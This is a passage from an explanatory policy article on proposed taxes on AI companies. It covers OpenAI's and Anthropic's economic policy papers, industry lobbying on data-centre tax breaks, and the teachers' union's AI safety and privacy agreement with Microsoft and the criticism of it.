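The paper also proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder reports that OpenAI left the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out together. Sanders's bill would instead take half of each company's stock.

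OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Axios reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, now favors "universal basic compute". This would give people access to AI's productive power instead of cash, so a school district could not use it to pay teachers' salaries.

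Some readers doubted OpenAI's motives, according to another Fortune article (2026). In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treated the paper as marketing by a company preparing to go public. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* also cautioned about the company's self-interest but argued for taking the proposals seriously. A better test of OpenAI's sincerity would be whether it supports a bill like Casar's, which would tax the company despite its losses.

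### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine groups of policy ideas, mostly from outside economists. Anthropic warned that these were not necessarily its own positions. The ideas included taxes on tokens and computing power, a value-added tax, and a low-rate tax on business wealth. The company did say that taxes on tokens and computing power "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce its own revenue and profit.

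One of the ideas comes close to what Weingarten later proposed. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a program for workers displaced by automation that would cost about $700 million a year at first. If the program had to grow, a tax on the AI revenue of companies with very high market values could pay for it. For comparison, an illustrative 1 percent tax on the earnings of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would raise nearly six times the initial cost, even if avoidance reduced the tax base by a tenth.

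In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) matched its recommendations to three levels of unemployment. At about 5 percent, it recommends measures such as training grants, wage insurance and investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10 percent, it recommends expanding unemployment insurance. It considers new taxes only at the third level, when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. These could include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, and levies on AI use measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, but Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

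That is a very high threshold. US unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in 2020, and estimates for 1933 are around 25 percent. Casar's bill would tax AI companies even when unemployment is below 5 percent, and Weingarten did not tie the tech tax to unemployment.

Anthropic also wrote that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Weingarten used the same phrase in point 10, but she meant payment for harm that AI is already doing, while Anthropic ties payment to "transformative returns" that may come later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a similar condition in June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he thinks such a tax could be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor.

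In the meantime, Anthropic has promised $350 million of its own money. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* allocates $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers. A 3 percent gross receipts tax would have cost Anthropic $489 million for the first half of 2026 alone, and Congress, rather than the company, would have decided how to spend the money.

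### Trade associations

Trade associations have opposed taxes on technology more openly. In February, NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed a Nebraska bill that would have taxed certain social media companies. NetChoice (2026) argued that the tax would violate the Internet Tax Freedom Act because the tax exempted offline businesses that also collect and sell consumer data. It also objected on First Amendment grounds because the tax singled out media companies by audience size. The first argument would not apply to a federal tech tax, and the second would probably matter only if Congress wrote the tax similarly.

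NetChoice has also defended tax breaks for data centers. In January its president, Steve DelBianco, testified against an Indiana bill to curtail the sales tax exemption for new, very large data centers. According to NetChoice, the committee adopted a substitute bill that DelBianco supported. In July NetChoice (2026) told Texas senators that the state's competitive tax climate attracts investment in data centers and AI. It compared the opportunity to the state's earlier bet on fracking.

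The property industry also has an interest in these tax breaks. *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026), an article in the Real Estate Roundtable's newsletter, Roundtable Weekly, explains that Wyden's August plan would make companies deduct the cost of data centers more slowly than other investments. The plan would also effectively shut out real estate investment trusts, companies through which many people invest in property. A tech tax on data centers could therefore face opposition from outside Big Tech.

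Technology companies in Maryland asked for a narrower change to an existing state tax. Talwani (2026), in *Tech Cos. Pitch $200M Change To Md. Data Services Tax*, reported that they wanted the state's 3 percent tax on many data services to exclude services used to provide other taxable services. Without that exclusion, the state can tax the same work twice, as a gross receipts tax on AI companies could.

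The industry accepts that it should pay more of its own electricity costs. In July President Trump announced a pledge under which data center operators would cover their facilities' electricity costs instead of passing them on to local communities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) responded that operators "should pay their own way", and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's association, welcomed Trump's approach in its *DCC Statement on Ratepayer Protection Pledge 2.0* (2026). Neither group was endorsing a tax. If operators kept the pledge, it would address the retirees' energy bills that Weingarten complained about, but it would do nothing for workers who lose their jobs.

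### The agreement with Microsoft

Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the National AI Safety and Privacy Standard on September 7, 2026, and announced it two days later. The full text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), has ten principles. They prohibit companion chatbots, most biometric data collection, and the use of student data to train AI models. Covered AI systems must allow human review of any decisions they make for teachers or pupils. When a district orders Microsoft to delete data, the company has up to 180 days to remove it from active systems, with some legal exceptions.

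The agreement doesn't mention the tech tax or require Microsoft to pay the union anything, but two of its terms could cost the company money. If a school district or user sues the academy or the AFT over one of Microsoft's educational AI products, Microsoft must defend the case and pay any damages. Within 12 months, it must also fund an independent study of how well AI products in schools work for different groups of pupils.

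The study appears to conflict with point 8 of Weingarten's plan, which says that industries should not pay for research on their own products. However, the agreement greatly limits Microsoft's control over the results. The academy or an academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the methods and conclusions. Microsoft's data scientists may advise them but cannot delay, edit or suppress the findings. This safeguard is sensible, but it covers only one study, and a research consortium would need money every year.

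The agreement has some large gaps. It covers generative AI products designed mainly for education but excludes general-purpose software for work, communication and search, even when schools use it. Microsoft can also use de-identified technical data to improve its products, though not to train generative models. Sparks points out that current AI models can often identify people in anonymized data by combining small details about them.

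Accounts differ on what a district must do to get the protections. *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reported Smith's statement that they would automatically take effect for every district on November 1. The signed text, however, requires a district to request them. In its fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, Microsoft likewise promises only to make them available for districts to add to their agreements. A district that wants to be able to sue should therefore request them.

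Once the protections are in its contract, a district can seek damages for a breach and end the contract if Microsoft does not fix a serious one. The academy can also enforce the standard, but it usually has to give Microsoft time to fix the problem first. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can withdraw with 60 days' notice. The bans on selling student data and training models with it continue permanently.

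### What a contract can do and what a tax can do

A contract can control how a company behaves. The tech tax would not stop Microsoft from training a model on a pupil's essay, but a district with the new terms could take the company to court for it. The union also got those terms without waiting for a legislature, after what the AFT called "months of intense negotiations". Weingarten said she chose a contract because federal health and education privacy laws "never envisioned the advent of AI".

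But a contract needs the company's consent. According to Sparks, Weingarten said in May that the companies were slow to accept the privacy standards because doing so would require them to change their products. The companies would presumably resist a large payment much more. A 3 percent tax on profit would cost Microsoft about $4.0 billion a year, and a company that volunteered to pay that much would be at a disadvantage against any competitor that did not.

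Anthropic makes a similar argument about slowing job losses. It writes that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others, so the rules should apply to all of them. A tax can do this because it would apply even to Google and Meta, which have not signed the union's standard. No company could cancel the tax with 60 days' notice, and it could also help people with no connection to schools, such as a bill collector who loses a job to AI.

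A privacy law would also cover every company, and it would address student data directly. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, praised the agreement but said the unions "should never have been in this position", according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. Golin wanted Congress and the states to set industry-wide standards that attorneys general could enforce. Weingarten wants such laws too, so the agreement is partly a stopgap for the union.

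### Criticism of the union's funding

The AFT has a plain conflict of interest, since it takes money from companies it wants to tax. Fortune (2025) described the companies' return as a chance to make inroads into schools and win over students. The $23 million pledge is not large for either side, averaging $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 per AFT member. The tax in the example above would cost Microsoft about 1,600 times its yearly contribution, so the company would have a strong reason to buy the union's goodwill if it thought it could.

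The harshest criticism comes from the far left. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that Microsoft signed the standard with an academy it pays for, and that union educators neither voted on the deal nor gave their views. The site is generally hostile to union leaders, but it is right about the two-year term and the exclusion of general-purpose software. It argues that the exclusion covers Microsoft 365 and Teams, which schools use every day.

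Its claim that the strictest rules bind only teachers is partly true. The academy must teach educators not to use AI for grading without human review or for automated discipline. That requirement doesn't restrict Microsoft, but the limits on tracking and biometrics do. The union's elected executive council had also endorsed the academy in 2025, though endorsing the partnership is not the same as voting on the agreement.

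Conservative critics worry about the union's influence rather than the companies'. In July the group Defending Education published a report on AI guidance from the AFT, the NEA and other education groups. According to Turner (2026), in *Casey Ryan Says AFT AI Plan Spreads $23 Million Education News*, the group complains that the guidance centers on equity and algorithmic bias. Casey Ryan accused the unions of using AI to promote their worldview to children. The report mentions the $23 million academy, but the group objects to what the union might teach with the money. Turner notes that it is unclear which classroom policies or materials support the allegations.

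Jones and Beam (2026) made a milder and more useful criticism in Tech Policy Press. Their article, *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan*, contrasted the speech with the union's recent partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft, but did not accuse the union of a conflict of interest. They asked who would pay for independent research if neither the federal government nor technology companies did. They also assumed that schools would get some of the tech tax revenue, which Weingarten had not said.

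The AFT mainly replies that it controls the training and that the companies have kept their promise not to influence it. Weingarten also says the union approached the companies first, which addresses the suspicion that they recruited the union but not the concern about depending on their money. The union has defended this kind of partnership for years. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a history on a campus labor blog, says the AFT presented an earlier deal with the company GPTZero as part of an effort to provide "guardrails" for classroom technology.

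The union's actions in 2026 are better evidence than its assurances that funding from technology companies has not bought its loyalty. It called for keeping student-facing AI out of elementary schools, where those companies would like to sell their products. In June the AFT gave a "hard no" to the federal AI bill, which it considered a giveaway to the industry.

The funding could still influence the union less visibly, such as in how hard it campaigns for the tax or which tax base it prefers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the academy's three funders, would for now owe nothing under a tax on earnings alone. But under Casar's bill, which the AFT endorsed, all three would probably have to pay.
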